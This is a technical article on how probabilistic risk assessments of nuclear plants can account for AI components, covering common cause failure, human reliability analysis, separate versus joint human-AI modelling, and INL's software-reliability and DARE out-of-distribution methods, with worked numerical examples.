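# AI in the risk models of nuclear plants: analysing the AI part separately or the human-AI team as one system

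## How nuclear risk models work and where an AI part could enter

Nuclear plants and their regulators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, to estimate how often a reactor accident could happen and what harm it would do. A PRA model lists accident sequences and assigns a frequency and a set of consequences to each. It combines the failure probabilities of equipment, such as pumps and valves, with those of the people who run and maintain the plant.

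Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates nuclear risk models because it can take over work from both equipment and people. A trained program might filter alarms for a control room crew, or watch for fire in place of a person. A risk analyst can give such a program its own failure probability, as for a pump, or can model the program and its users together. The two choices can produce very different estimates of accident frequency because of how the parts of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) fit together.

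The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The definition goes back to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. In modern probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), analysts also address a fourth question, which appears in the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*: how confident they are in their answers to the other three.

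The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes three levels of nuclear PRA. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would reach the environment and how quickly. Level 3 estimates the health effects and economic losses. Uncertainty grows with each level. An AI component that helps run or protect the reactor enters at Level 1.

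### A small worked model

An analyst starts with the initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to core damage, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe. The analyst estimates how often each event occurs and identifies the combinations of failures that would turn it into an accident. The accident frequency is the frequency of the initiating event times the probability of each combination, summed over all the combinations.

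Take an initiating event that happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A safety system should respond automatically, and fails to do so with probability 0.001. The operators should then start a back-up by hand, and fail with probability 0.01. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no real plant.) Multiplied together they give:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents per year

That is one accident in a million years, and this result assumes independence. The last factor in the product should be the conditional probability that the operators fail *given that the safety system has already failed*. It equals 0.01 only if the safety system's failure does not change the operators' probability of failing.

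When a safety system fails, the operators might be more likely to fail too, because both failures can have the same cause. Suppose one faulty sensor feeds both the safety system and the control room display. Because the sensor gives a normal signal, the safety system does not start, and the operators, who see a normal display, do not start the back-up. The more often the two failures share a cause, the higher the conditional probability that the operators fail given that the safety system has failed.

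| Probability that the operators fail once the safety system has failed | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 1 (complete dependence) | 0.0001 |

Dependence between the two failures can change the result by a factor of 100 even if the average reliability of the safety system and of the operators stays the same. In 10,000 initiating events, for example, the safety system might fail in 10, and a crew that attempts the back-up task every time might fail in 100. The expected number of events in which both fail is 0.1 if the failures are independent, but 10 under complete dependence, where the crew fails every time the safety system does. The separate failure totals are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to examine the failures jointly or understand the mechanism that connects them.

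This is dependence in the sense that matters here: one failure changes the probability of another.

### Event trees, fault trees and common cause failure

Analysts draw the small model as an event tree, a diagram that follows an initiating event through the success or failure of each safety function. The tree has three end points. The safety system works in 0.0999 cases a year, it fails and the operators recover the situation in 0.000099, and both fail in the remaining 0.000001.

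The figure of 0.001 for the safety system comes from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a whole system and breaks it down into combinations of smaller failures. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the larger failure, their probabilities roughly add. If all of them must occur together, their probabilities multiply, again provided they are independent. The breakdown stops at basic events, each with its own probability.

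The NRC's glossary of risk terms defines a basic event as an element of the risk model that analysts do not break down further because the failure data do not support more detail. Basic events are usually either unavailable equipment or human errors. Analysts could easily add an AI component to a fault tree as a basic event, but under this definition they would need failure data for it.

The tree itself shows some dependence between failures. In the glossary's example, a plant loses its outside power supply and then its emergency diesel generators. The electric cooling pumps cannot run even if they are sound, so the smallest combination of failures that stops the cooling, called a minimal cutset, contains only the lost supply and the failed generators. Software finds these combinations automatically once the tree shows that the pumps need electricity.

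Common cause failure, in which several items fail from one shared cause, is harder to draw. The glossary gives the example of two diesel generators that bad fuel oil can keep from starting. The items don't have to fail in the same way. A plugged radiator might stop one generator from starting and make the other break down while running, and this is still a common cause failure.

The simplest way to quantify common-cause failures is the beta factor model, which the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own analysts, describes along with more detailed models. In the beta factor model, a fraction beta of each item's failure probability comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest is independent. If two redundant pumps each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. With an illustrative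 beta of 0.1, the independent part is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081, and the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the probability under full independence, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

The NRC's own plant models use a refinement, the alpha factor model, whose parameters are estimated by counting how many of the recorded failure events in a group of similar components involved one component, how many involved two, and so on. The agency's database holds 341 common cause events from 1989 to 2021. AI components are too new to nuclear plants to have a comparable record. The groups also normally contain only redundant components within one system, because that is how the industry collects the data. According to the handbook, leaving out failures shared between systems is not conservative. If an AI program served several systems at once,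 the failures it caused across them would normally be left out. And if two redundant channels ran identical copies of one trained program on the same data, an input that produced an error in one copy would produce it in the other, so beta for that kind of fault would be close to 1.

### How analysts estimate human failure

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies human failures and estimates their probabilities. In the small model, analysts would have to use HRA to justify the 0.01 for the operators. They commonly sort human failures by when they occur. Type A failures, or pre-initiator errors, are mistakes in maintenance or testing that leave a hidden fault before any accident begins. Type B failures cause the initiating event, and type C failures occur in the response to it.

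Most HRA methods work in the same way, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, describe. The analyst takes a standard human error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for the context. The conditions that raise or lower it are performance-influencing factors. SPAR-H, a method in wide use at the NRC, has eight of them:

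- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- ergonomics and the human-machine interface
- fitness for duty
- work processes

The analyst multiplies the standard value by a number for each factor that matters. For example, a standard value of 0.01 and a combined multiplier of 5 give 0.05. Large multipliers could push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so in that case the method divides the product by (standard value × (multiplier − 1) + 1). With a standard value of 0.01 and a multiplier of 200, the raw product is 2 and the corrected value is about 0.67.

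A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, breaks the task into mental functions: detecting a cue, understanding the situation, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. It estimates the probability of failure in these functions and, separately, the probability that the crew runs out of time. This finer division would suit an analyst who expects an AI tool to help with one function and hurt another, for example by making a cue easier to detect but suggesting a wrong explanation for it.

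Human error probabilities are high compared with the failure probabilities of nuclear equipment. According to the NRC's handbook, they typically range from 0.1 to 0.0001 for actions after an initiating event, and analysts should not normally assign a value below 0.00001 to a single failure, because at such low values neglected causes begin to dominate. The handbook cites the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators had hours to respond and still made mistakes.

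Risk models also account for dependence between human failures, where one error makes another more likely. The NRC attributes this to mindset. A crew forms a wrong picture of the situation, keeps it, and makes a second error for the same reason as the first. Misleading feedback or several actions that rely on one cue can produce this pattern, and a new crew, a long interval or a fresh cue can break it. SPAR-H rates dependence as zero, low, moderate, high or complete. When two or more human failures occur in the same sequence, their joint probability should not fall below 0.00001 unless the analyst can justify treating them as nearly independent. For example, two independent errors with a probability of 0.001 each would have a joint probability of 0.000001, which this minimum would raise to 0.00001.

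These rules concern people, but a diagnosis displayed by an AI tool is a cue for the crew. If the crew bases three later actions on a wrong diagnosis, all three could be wrong.

### Where an AI part could enter

Andreas Bye works at the Halden project, a research programme in Norway under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), he sorts the possible uses of AI by how they relate to the control loop, by which he means the functions, including human operators, that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. His categories can be compared with the parts of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

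The innermost level consists of automatic controllers, such as those that hold the water in a tank at a set level. Bye mentions a machine-learning controller from the chemical industry that did this job where a classic controller could not be used. If such a controller malfunctioned in a nuclear plant, it could cause an initiating event. An AI component within a safety system would belong in that system's fault tree. Alarm filters and diagnosis tools act through the operators, so their effect would appear in the human error probabilities and the dependence between errors.

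Maintenance, design and the review of past events are outside the loop. Most AI uses at US plants today, such as sorting defect reports, fall in these areas, where engineers have more time to check the results. Bye still links this work to safety through type A failures, because an error in maintenance or design can leave a fault that stays hidden until someone needs the equipment. A language model that searches old event reports is an offline tool until someone connects it to a system that advises the control room. Bye would then treat it like any other adviser in the loop.

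### Three kinds of software

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote. It produces the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same, and engineers can compare that output with a written specification. Software does not wear out like a pump. Its faults are in the code from the start and cause a failure when a particular combination of inputs arrives. A software failure probability therefore describes how often conditions in the plant will trigger a fault nobody has found.

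Training a machine-learning model adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. In a *fixed* model, the developers then freeze the parameters. Bye points out that such a model can, to a certain extent, be validated to give the same output for the same input, and can in many ways be treated as deterministic software. This repeatability makes testing easier, but a fixed model will also repeat its wrong answers. There is also no written rule to inspect. Skogstad and colleagues observe that deep-learning systems have millions or billions of parameters, which makes their behaviour hard and perhaps impossible to predict reliably. If the developers let the model keep learning in service, any analysis of it soon goes out of date.

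The weakness that matters most for a PRA is that a model can be unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. The model normally still produces an output, which may carry no sign that it is unreliable. Plants have a great deal of data from normal operation and very little from accidents, while a PRA deals almost entirely with accidents. A model might be wrong once in 10,000 routine cases but half the time after a pipe break. The second error rate belongs in the accident sequence, but ordinary test results do not include it.

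A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Its parameters are also usually fixed, but the software around it commonly picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Small changes of wording can have the same effect. LLMs also hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. Bye remarks that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 percent of the time, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. He does not say whether the nuclear figure is per hour or per demand, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. If both are taken per use, however, an error rate of 6 percent is 60,000 times too high, and no plausible choice of unit would close that gap.

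### Separate and joint analysis

At a conference on probabilistic safety assessment in Pittsburgh in July 2026, Bye asked whether analysts can assess an AI component in isolation or have to treat the people and the AI as a single system. He thinks human reliability analysis (HRA) methods that start from the human can still be used.

*Separate analysis* gives the AI component its own failure probability and models the human task apart from it. *Joint analysis* models the people and the AI as one system, with human performance conditional on what the AI does. For a tool that suggests a diagnosis to a crew, the joint calculation is:

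P(team fails) = P(AI wrong) × P(crew fails, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(crew fails, given AI right)

Separate and joint analyses can give very different results. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a crew without AI fails with probability 0.01. An analyst who treats the AI and the crew as independent barriers multiplies these and gets a failure probability of 0.0005. But if crews tend to follow the tool, they might fail with probability 0.003 when it is right and 0.15 when it is wrong. The joint calculation then gives 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.003, or about 0.0104, which is roughly twenty times the first result and slightly worse than the crew alone.

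The formula also shows that the simple product assumes a crew never fails when the AI is right, and that a wrong suggestion does not make the crew more likely to fail. Both assumptions could hold in a particular case, but someone would have to check them.

Separate analysis has advantages when its assumptions are close to true. Bye calls this favourable condition confinement. If the AI's input and output are limited, engineers can test it for its intended use, and back-up safety systems can handle the consequences if it fails. A probability obtained this way can go into a fault tree like any other. Bye leaves open which criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether AI will bring common cause failures that nobody is thinking about now.

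Joint analysis needs data that are hard to get. A good AI tool rarely makes errors, so researchers would have to stage them in a simulator to see how crews respond, and might have to repeat the work when the tool or the training changed. The conditional probabilities may also drift while the tool stays the same. Skogstad and colleagues expect people to rely more on an AI system as it improves, to lose practice and to intervene less readily. The 0.15 in the example would then rise gradually over the years, with no single event to prompt a new analysis.

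The two definitions are the ends of a range, with other options between them. An analyst can keep a separate probability for the AI and add a dependence level between its failure and the crew's, much as HRA does for two human errors. The analyst can also include the quality of the AI tool in the human error probability as a performance-influencing factor. Skogstad and colleagues suggest several existing factors that could cover it: the human-machine interface, task complexity, training, and perhaps one day teamwork. They warn that nobody set the values of these factors with AI in mind. Having several possible factors also creates a risk of double counting. The NRC's handbook tells analysts to adjust only one factor for each underlying cause, but an analyst could easily count a confusing AI display under interface, complexity and training at once.

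## Software in digital reactor protection systems

Before machine learning, analysts had to add software to nuclear PRA, also with almost no useful failure record. Plants have been replacing the analog circuits in their protection systems with digital equipment. These systems include the reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down, and the engineered safety features actuation system, which starts the emergency cooling and containment systems. Designers build each system from redundant copies, called trains or divisions, so that one failure does not disable its function. But if every train runs the same program, a fault in it is present in all of them.

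Analysts treated software separately, giving it its own basic events in the fault tree alongside those for processors and circuit boards, and looked for ways to estimate the probabilities of software failure. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, has developed a set of methods for this. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps: find the hazards, estimate their probabilities, and calculate the consequences for the plant.

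### What a software failure probability means

Software does not wear out but fails when an input triggers a latent defect, so the probability of failure on a demand is:

P(failure) = P(defect present) × P(triggering input arrives, given the defect)

For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that a defect is present and a 1 percent chance that a demand triggers it, the probability of failure per demand is 0.0001. A pump could have the same failure probability, but the number means something different for software, because the program either has the defect and fails on average in one demand out of a hundred, or does not have it and never fails in this way. The first probability reflects the analyst's uncertainty about a fixed fact, and only the second describes chance events in the plant.

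Repeating an identical test 10,000 times adds no evidence, because the result will be the same each time. The tests have to vary the way real demands would.

Engineers and risk analysts disagree about whether to estimate the probability of such failures. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026) summarises the dispute from a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. Engineers generally hold that nobody can quantify the probability of a systematic error, which is specific to one design and causes a failure every time its trigger occurs. Risk analysts group failures by their effect on the PRA model and estimate their likelihood from data, models or expert judgement.

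The engineers' premise still allows software to have a probability of failure, since the trigger occurs only sometimes and nobody knows which defects are present. It is a stronger objection to using a probability from other software, which has different defects and triggers. Analysts often do this anyway, and when they have no specific data, they sometimes use a generic value of 0.0001 per demand. The same figure is the upper limit for the strictest safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, but there it is a design target, not a measured result. INL's methods are meant to replace the generic value with an estimate for a particular program.

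### Hazard analysis of the control structure

INL's hazard analysis builds on systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then maps the control structure: which parts of the system send commands, which parts carry them out, and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

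- the system does not give the command when the plant needs it
- the system gives the command when it is hazardous to do so
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command lasts too long or stops too soon

In a reactor trip system, the first of these is a missing shutdown signal. The analyst enters the failures in a fault tree and marks where redundant parts contain the same software, because those parts could fail together.

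INL tried this on an early design of a safety system by GE-Hitachi, a reactor manufacturer. It used fault trees to compare two versions of the design and found that in the later one, which had additional voting devices, an independent failure in one division no longer blocked the others. INL's analysis also gave a more specific list of failures than the manufacturer's own tree, with two possible common cause failures in the software instead of one. When both trees used the manufacturer's failure probabilities, the overall results had the same order of magnitude.

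### BAHAMAS: from developers' errors to a failure probability

The next step is to estimate probabilities for the software failures on the list. INL has one method for programs with plenty of test data and another, the Bayesian and Human Reliability Analysis-aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software (BAHAMAS), for programs with little or none. BAHAMAS is based on the idea that people put defects into software and other people fail to remove them. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that feed into it.

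The analyst divides the development work into six stages: concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and maintenance. The analyst then assigns a human error probability to each task within a stage, using values from an older HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. A task in which the developer could leave something out or put something wrong in has a median error probability of 0.006. Misunderstanding a new problem has a median probability of 0.0001, which INL took from the value for a control room team with an hour to diagnose an abnormal event. The analyst adds the task probabilities to get the probability that the stage introduces defects.

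The next factor is the type of defect. Past software projects supply the usual proportions of eight types, such as errors in an algorithm, in timing or in the interface between modules. Reviews then remove some of the defects. INL represents this with the expression:

share of defects left = e^(−4 × coverage × number of reviews)

Coverage is the fraction of the relevant kinds of check that the reviewers carried out. One complete review leaves about 1.8 percent of the defects. A table gives the probability that a remaining defect of each type will cause each of the four kinds of unsafe command.

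A simplified example for one stage and one type of defect shows how the factors combine. The task count and review quality are illustrative, and the other values are medians or averages from INL's tables.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Ten coding tasks, each with an error probability of 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Share of defects that are algorithm errors | 0.53 |
| Share left after one complete review | 0.018 |
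| Probability that such a defect causes a missing command | 0.22 |
| Product | about 0.00013 |

The full calculation combines all six stages and all eight defect types, and samples from probability distributions to estimate an uncertainty range. In an INL case study of a reactor trip system, BAHAMAS gave a total software failure probability of 0.000187, close to the generic value of 0.0001.

This closeness is weak support for the method, because the result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested against failures in service. The review formula has the largest effect. A second complete review would divide the result in the example by about 55, to roughly 0.000002. Under the formula, every review is equally effective at removing defects, as if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two reviewers who misread the same requirement would probably miss the same defect, and HRA for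 operators has rules for this kind of dependence. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that a different formula might be better and that their uncertainty ranges don't account for the choice of formula.

The human error values are also questionable, because INL had no readily available HRA method for software development and extended one written for work inside a nuclear plant. The table that links defects to failures is uncertain too. It gives 0.22 for an algorithm error that causes a missing command, but INL got 0.44 when it used a language-processing model to sort about 3,500 defect reports from database software.

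INL's assumption that a remaining defect will be triggered with probability 1 also raises the result. BAHAMAS estimates only the first factor in the formula for failure on demand, whether a defect is present. Its result is therefore closer to the probability that the program contains a harmful defect than to the fraction of demands on which it fails.

### Failures shared between trains

Redundancy protects against software failures only if the trains fail separately. If two trains each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.000001. If a tenth of each train's failures are shared, the beta factor model gives 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, for the shared part, and the independent part adds less than 0.000001. The probability that both fail is then about 0.0001, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. A third train would shrink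 the independent part, but the total would still be about 0.0001.

An NRC-sponsored study from 1998 found the same pattern in a model of a digital system that starts emergency cooling. As the assumed beta rose from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 0.2, the system's unavailability rose from 0.0000017 to 0.000019 and then 0.000042. The authors had to assume these betas because they had no data on shared failures of digital equipment in nuclear plants.

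Analysts still disagree about the right value. EPRI proposes a general value of 0.05, based on pooled data, for plants that can show they have dealt with systematic errors through its engineering process. For identical software modules, analysts often assume complete dependence, a beta of 1. INL scores the defences against shared failure in seven areas, including testing, safety culture and the similarity of the inputs, which carries the most weight. The scores add up to a share between about 0.0008 for the strongest defences and 0.76 for the weakest. For two trains that each fail with probability 0.001, these choices give:

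| Shared fraction of failures | Basis | Both trains fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | EPRI's general value | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | The worked example | 0.0001 |
| 0.76 | Weakest defences on INL's scale | 0.00076 |
| 1 | Identical software modules | 0.001 |

The last row of the table also applies to identical copies of a trained model that receive the same data, so a second copy adds no protection against the model's errors. Separate sensors would give the copies slightly different inputs, so near the edge of the region where the model is wrong, one copy might make an error while the other does not. Beta would then be somewhat below 1, but an analyst would need evidence to claim a value as low as 0.1.

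An owner might also install the model in several reactor units. Two units at one site could face the same unusual conditions together, for example when a storm cuts off outside power to both. Multiplying their failure probabilities in a PRA would then be the same mistake as multiplying those of two trains. Units at distant sites would share the weakness but would rarely face the trigger at the same time. On the other hand, engineers who found an error at one unit would know to correct it at all of them.

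### Failures shared between systems

Software can also cause failures across different systems, and conventional common cause models normally leave these failures out. In a digital design that INL analysed earlier, the reactor trip system and the engineered safety features system used processors in the same rack. Even separately written programs can fail in the same way. In 1990, four mathematics programs from different companies, written in different languages, produced the same incorrect results.

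INL therefore groups components by the inputs, functional requirements, and software designs they might share. A functional requirement specifies what the software must do, so a mistake in it can end up in two programs that share no code. The analyst considers every possible combination within each category. A category with N possibilities has 2^N − 1 combinations, and multiplying these numbers across the categories gives the number of groups.

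Take one common input, two functions (trip and safety features) and two software designs. The number of groups is 1 × 3 × 3, or nine. A trip-system component that runs the first design can fail alone or in four kinds of shared failure:

- with other trip-system components that run the same design
- with trip-system components that run either design
- with components of both systems that run the same design
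- with components of both systems and both designs

The fault tree for this one component then has five basic events, where a simple model would have one or two. The number of groups grows quickly, and Shorthill and colleagues expect experts to have to screen out the unlikely ones. They leave estimating the groups' probabilities to future research. So far the method is better for finding shared failures than for estimating how often they will happen.

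The NRC study recommends a different treatment when one digital failure directly disables several pieces of equipment. The analyst can model the dependence in the logic of the PRA by using the same basic event wherever the device's failure matters. A beta factor is more useful for separate devices that might contain the same hidden defect. A plant could need the first treatment for a shared processor and a beta factor for copies of one program on different processors.

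### What the operating record can support

Better failure data would reduce the need for assumptions. The NRC asked INL whether existing records from US plants could supply reliability estimates for digital equipment. INL searched two databases for the resulting 2026 study.

Nuclear plants must send event reports to the NRC. A keyword search of 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 picked out 206, and a manual check found that 43 of these involved digital failures. Hardware accounted for 23 of them and software for 20. Nine of the software failures came from design or modelling errors, five from incorrect logic settings, five from wrong configurations or setpoints, and one from an inadequate procedure. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips in the period.

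The second database belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and includes less serious events. It contains 636 potential digital failures between 1997 and 2023, of which 178 involved software. The records give no known cause for 61 percent of the software failures and 89 percent of the hardware failures. More than half of the 636 events occurred in radiation monitoring systems and plant process computers, which PRAs generally don't model, so the raw count is a poor measure of risk.

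A larger obstacle is that the industry database records demands and running hours for equipment such as pumps and valves, but not for software. To estimate a failure probability, an analyst needs the number of demands as well as the number of failures. Twenty failures in 20,000 demands would give 0.001, while twenty in two million would give 0.00001. Analysts could use the figures for the hardware connected to each failed program, but this would leave out all the programs that never failed, so the estimate would probably be too high.

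A rate of computer-related failures can be estimated for commercial aviation because the hours of service are known. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of service, or about 0.0000002 failures per hour. Reporting was voluntary, so this figure is a lower bound and the true rate is probably higher.

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), written by two of the study's authors and its NRC project manager, finds that the data can support classifying events and screening failures for a PRA. Routine reliability estimates like those for hardware will need device identifiers, demand counts or running hours, and better records of causes.

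The evidence on shared failures is also limited. In an earlier review cited by Liu and colleagues, Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 digital events between 2005 and 2016 and judged 18 of them to be potential or confirmed common cause failures. This suggests that shared failures deserve attention, but 18 out of 97 can't be read as a beta factor, because the events came from many kinds of equipment and some only had the potential to affect several components.

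### What carries over to machine learning

Much of this structure also suits a fixed machine-learning model. It can fail when an input falls in a region where its learned function is wrong, much as other software fails when a trigger exposes a latent defect. The hazard analysis can stay largely the same, because a missing or late shutdown command is unsafe whatever kind of program should have sent it. The method of grouping components still applies, but training data would have to become a fourth category, because two models from different suppliers could fail on the same input if both learned from the same simulated accidents. With two data sets, the nine groups in the earlier example would become 27.

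BAHAMAS is harder to transfer to machine-learning models. A defect in conventional software comes from something a person specified, wrote or changed incorrectly, but Shorthill and colleagues explain that the training data define a machine-learning model's function. Developers may remove noise and anomalies from the data, or use artificial faults that differ from real ones. A model can therefore have a serious weakness even if its code is correct.

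An analyst could treat some of this as human error, for example when a developer mislabels data or leaves out a type of accident. But the eight defect types in BAHAMAS do not include gaps in the training data, and the historical proportions come from conventional software. The review formula would also need new evidence, because reviewers can't check a model's parameters the way they check code.

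A more fundamental problem is that BAHAMAS assumes every remaining defect will be triggered. The probability that a conventional protection program contains a harmful defect is informative because the program might have none. A trained model, however, almost certainly gives wrong answers for some inputs. If analysts counted those inputs as defects and assumed that the plant would produce them, they would get a failure probability near 1 even for a very good model. They need to estimate how often the plant will produce such inputs, a factor that BAHAMAS leaves out.

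Developers usually estimate this from test data kept out of training. The estimate is valid if inputs in service follow the same distribution as the training data, but Shorthill and colleagues warn that real data do not always meet this condition. INL has therefore developed a separate reliability measure for machine-learning predictions, which compares each new input with the training data.

### Developers inside the analysis, operators outside it

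Even this separate analysis of software accounts for some human error. BAHAMAS estimates the probability of software failure from the errors of developers and reviewers, so a badly run project should get a higher probability than a careful one. The calculation leaves out the plant's operators, so the software gets the same failure probability whether the crew has a clear independent signal to shut the reactor down by hand or relies on a display fed by the same faulty program.

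The rest of the PRA has to cover that difference by using a human error probability conditional on how the software failed. A missing command and a late command could leave the crew with different cues and amounts of time. The technical reviewers of the NRC study therefore advised that PRAs of digital systems should include the related human actions, particularly those that matter for safety or risk.

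## A neural network that estimates fuel temperature

Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE) is INL's measure of the reliability of machine-learning predictions. INL tested it on a neural network that estimates reactor fuel temperature during an accident. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple calculations with adjustable parameters.

The neural network is part of Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC), an experimental system that advises reactor operators. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for a simulator of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a former sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. NAMAC contains several digital twins, which are computer models that use plant data to estimate or predict the state of real equipment. One twin diagnoses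 the present state of the reactor and another lists the possible control actions. A third forecasts the result of each action, and a fourth ranks the actions so that NAMAC can recommend one.

The network in INL's test is a diagnostic twin. It estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which sensors generally can't measure because the fuel bundle leaves too little room for them. Its inputs, which sensors can measure, are the total coolant flow through the core and the coolant temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core. An error in the estimate would carry over into the forecast and could lead to a wrong recommendation.

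The accident is a partial loss of coolant flow. One of the reactor's two main pumps slows down, and the other has to speed up to compensate.

### How DARE scores a prediction

DARE is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It runs alongside the network and measures how close each new case is to the training cases. It does not use the network's internal parameters, so it could work with other models of the same general kind.

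The closeness between a new case and one training case is:

K = e^(−2D)

D is the distance between the two cases. DARE scales each quantity by an interpolation length, which the analyst chooses to express how far from a training point the network's answers remain credible. With INL's standard settings, K falls from 1 for identical cases to 0.2 at half the interpolation length. If two cases differ in only one quantity, the formula simplifies to:

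K = 0.2^(2 × difference ÷ interpolation length)

For example, with an interpolation length of 20 °C and a training point 5 °C away, K is 0.2^0.5, or about 0.45. If the point is 10 °C away, K is 0.2. If the cases differ in several quantities, DARE squares the scaled differences, adds them and takes the square root of the sum.

One close training point could be an outlier, so DARE averages K over several nearby points. The score for the prediction is:

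r = Q × average K

Q is the network's success rate on its training data. DARE accepts the prediction if r is above a threshold, which INL set at 0.5. Suppose the three nearest training points are 2, 4 and 5 °C away on one axis. Their K values are 0.72, 0.53 and 0.45, which average 0.57. If Q is 0.9, r is 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.51, slightly above the threshold, so DARE accepts the prediction. In the tests INL set Q to 1, so r was the average closeness.

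Shorthill and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary. They say that 0.5 means the case lies, on average, within half the interpolation length of the training points, but their formula is stricter. With an interpolation length of 20 °C, K drops to 0.5 at a distance of about 4.3 °C, not 10 °C.

DARE includes the network's output in the comparison. Suppose the plenum temperature is 520 °C and the flow is 350 kilograms per second. Many training cases have similar inputs, so the average closeness is at least 0.75 when only the inputs are compared. But if the network gives a fuel temperature of 690 °C, the closeness falls to zero, because no training case combines those inputs with such hot fuel. DARE can therefore reject an implausible output even when the inputs are similar to those in the training data.

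This also explains why accepted predictions should rarely be wrong. With interpolation lengths of 20, at least one training case must lie within about 4.3 °C of the prediction and have nearly the same inputs. If the fuel temperature changes smoothly with flow and plenum temperature, the true value can't be far from the prediction. But a table of the training cases would then give nearly the same answer, so the network adds little wherever DARE accepts its predictions.

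The argument also assumes that the inputs relate to the fuel temperature in the same way in the simulator and in the real plant. For instance, a blockage in one fuel channel could overheat the fuel there while hardly changing the total flow or the mixed coolant temperature. The inputs and the prediction would both resemble the training data, so DARE could accept an estimate that was much too low.

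### What the tests found

INL trained the network on 125 simulated accidents, or transients, in which the first pump slowed by different amounts and at different rates. It then tested the network with DARE on three sets of 255 new transients. Each transient lasted 200 seconds and had 2,000 time steps, so the network made 510,000 predictions per set. INL counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated fuel temperature.

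The first set resembled the training data. In the second, the fuel reached 728 °C, above the training maximum of 698 °C. In the third, it stayed colder. The main setting used interpolation lengths of 20 °C for the two temperatures and 20 kilograms per second for the flow, and averaged over three training points.

| Test set | Wrong predictions before filtering | Correct predictions that DARE rejected | Share of all correct predictions | Predictions accepted |
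|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 80,310 | 46,227 | 10.8% | 75% |
| Hotter | 108,590 | 240,333 | 59.9% | 32% |
| Colder | 121,195 | 178,829 | 46.0% | 41% |

According to INL's results, DARE accepted no wrong predictions in any of the three sets. Without the filter, 16 to 24 percent of the predictions would have been wrong.

The figures for the hotter set differ from those INL published. INL's table of filtered results counts all 348,923 rejected predictions as correct, which puts the share of correct predictions rejected at 68.4 percent. But its table for the unfiltered network shows only 401,410 correct predictions in this set, and DARE accepted 161,077 of them. DARE must therefore have rejected 240,333 correct predictions, or 59.9 percent, along with all 108,590 wrong ones, which is a better result than INL published.

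There are also two smaller inconsistencies. For the similar set, the unfiltered table lists 80,310 wrong predictions, while the filtered table lists 80,130 rejected and none accepted. The tables do not account for the other 180, so the result of zero accepted errors is slightly less certain than it looks. For the colder set, INL gives the unfiltered network a perfect summary score of 1.00, although nearly a quarter of its predictions were wrong. The counts give a score of about 0.87.

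The last column of the table matters as much as the fact that DARE accepted no wrong predictions. In the hotter set, which contains the most severe accidents, the network would have supplied an estimate less than a third of the time. In the one transient from this set that INL shows in detail, DARE accepted predictions only in about the first 25 seconds. The operators would have had no estimate for the rest of the accident, even though many of the rejected predictions were correct.

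Shorthill and colleagues defend these rejections, arguing that a correct answer without nearby training data might be a coincidence, and that people can trace an accepted answer back to the data that support it. This is reasonable for a safety system, but a PRA has to include missing estimates as well as wrong ones, and the two could affect the crew differently.

### How the settings change the results

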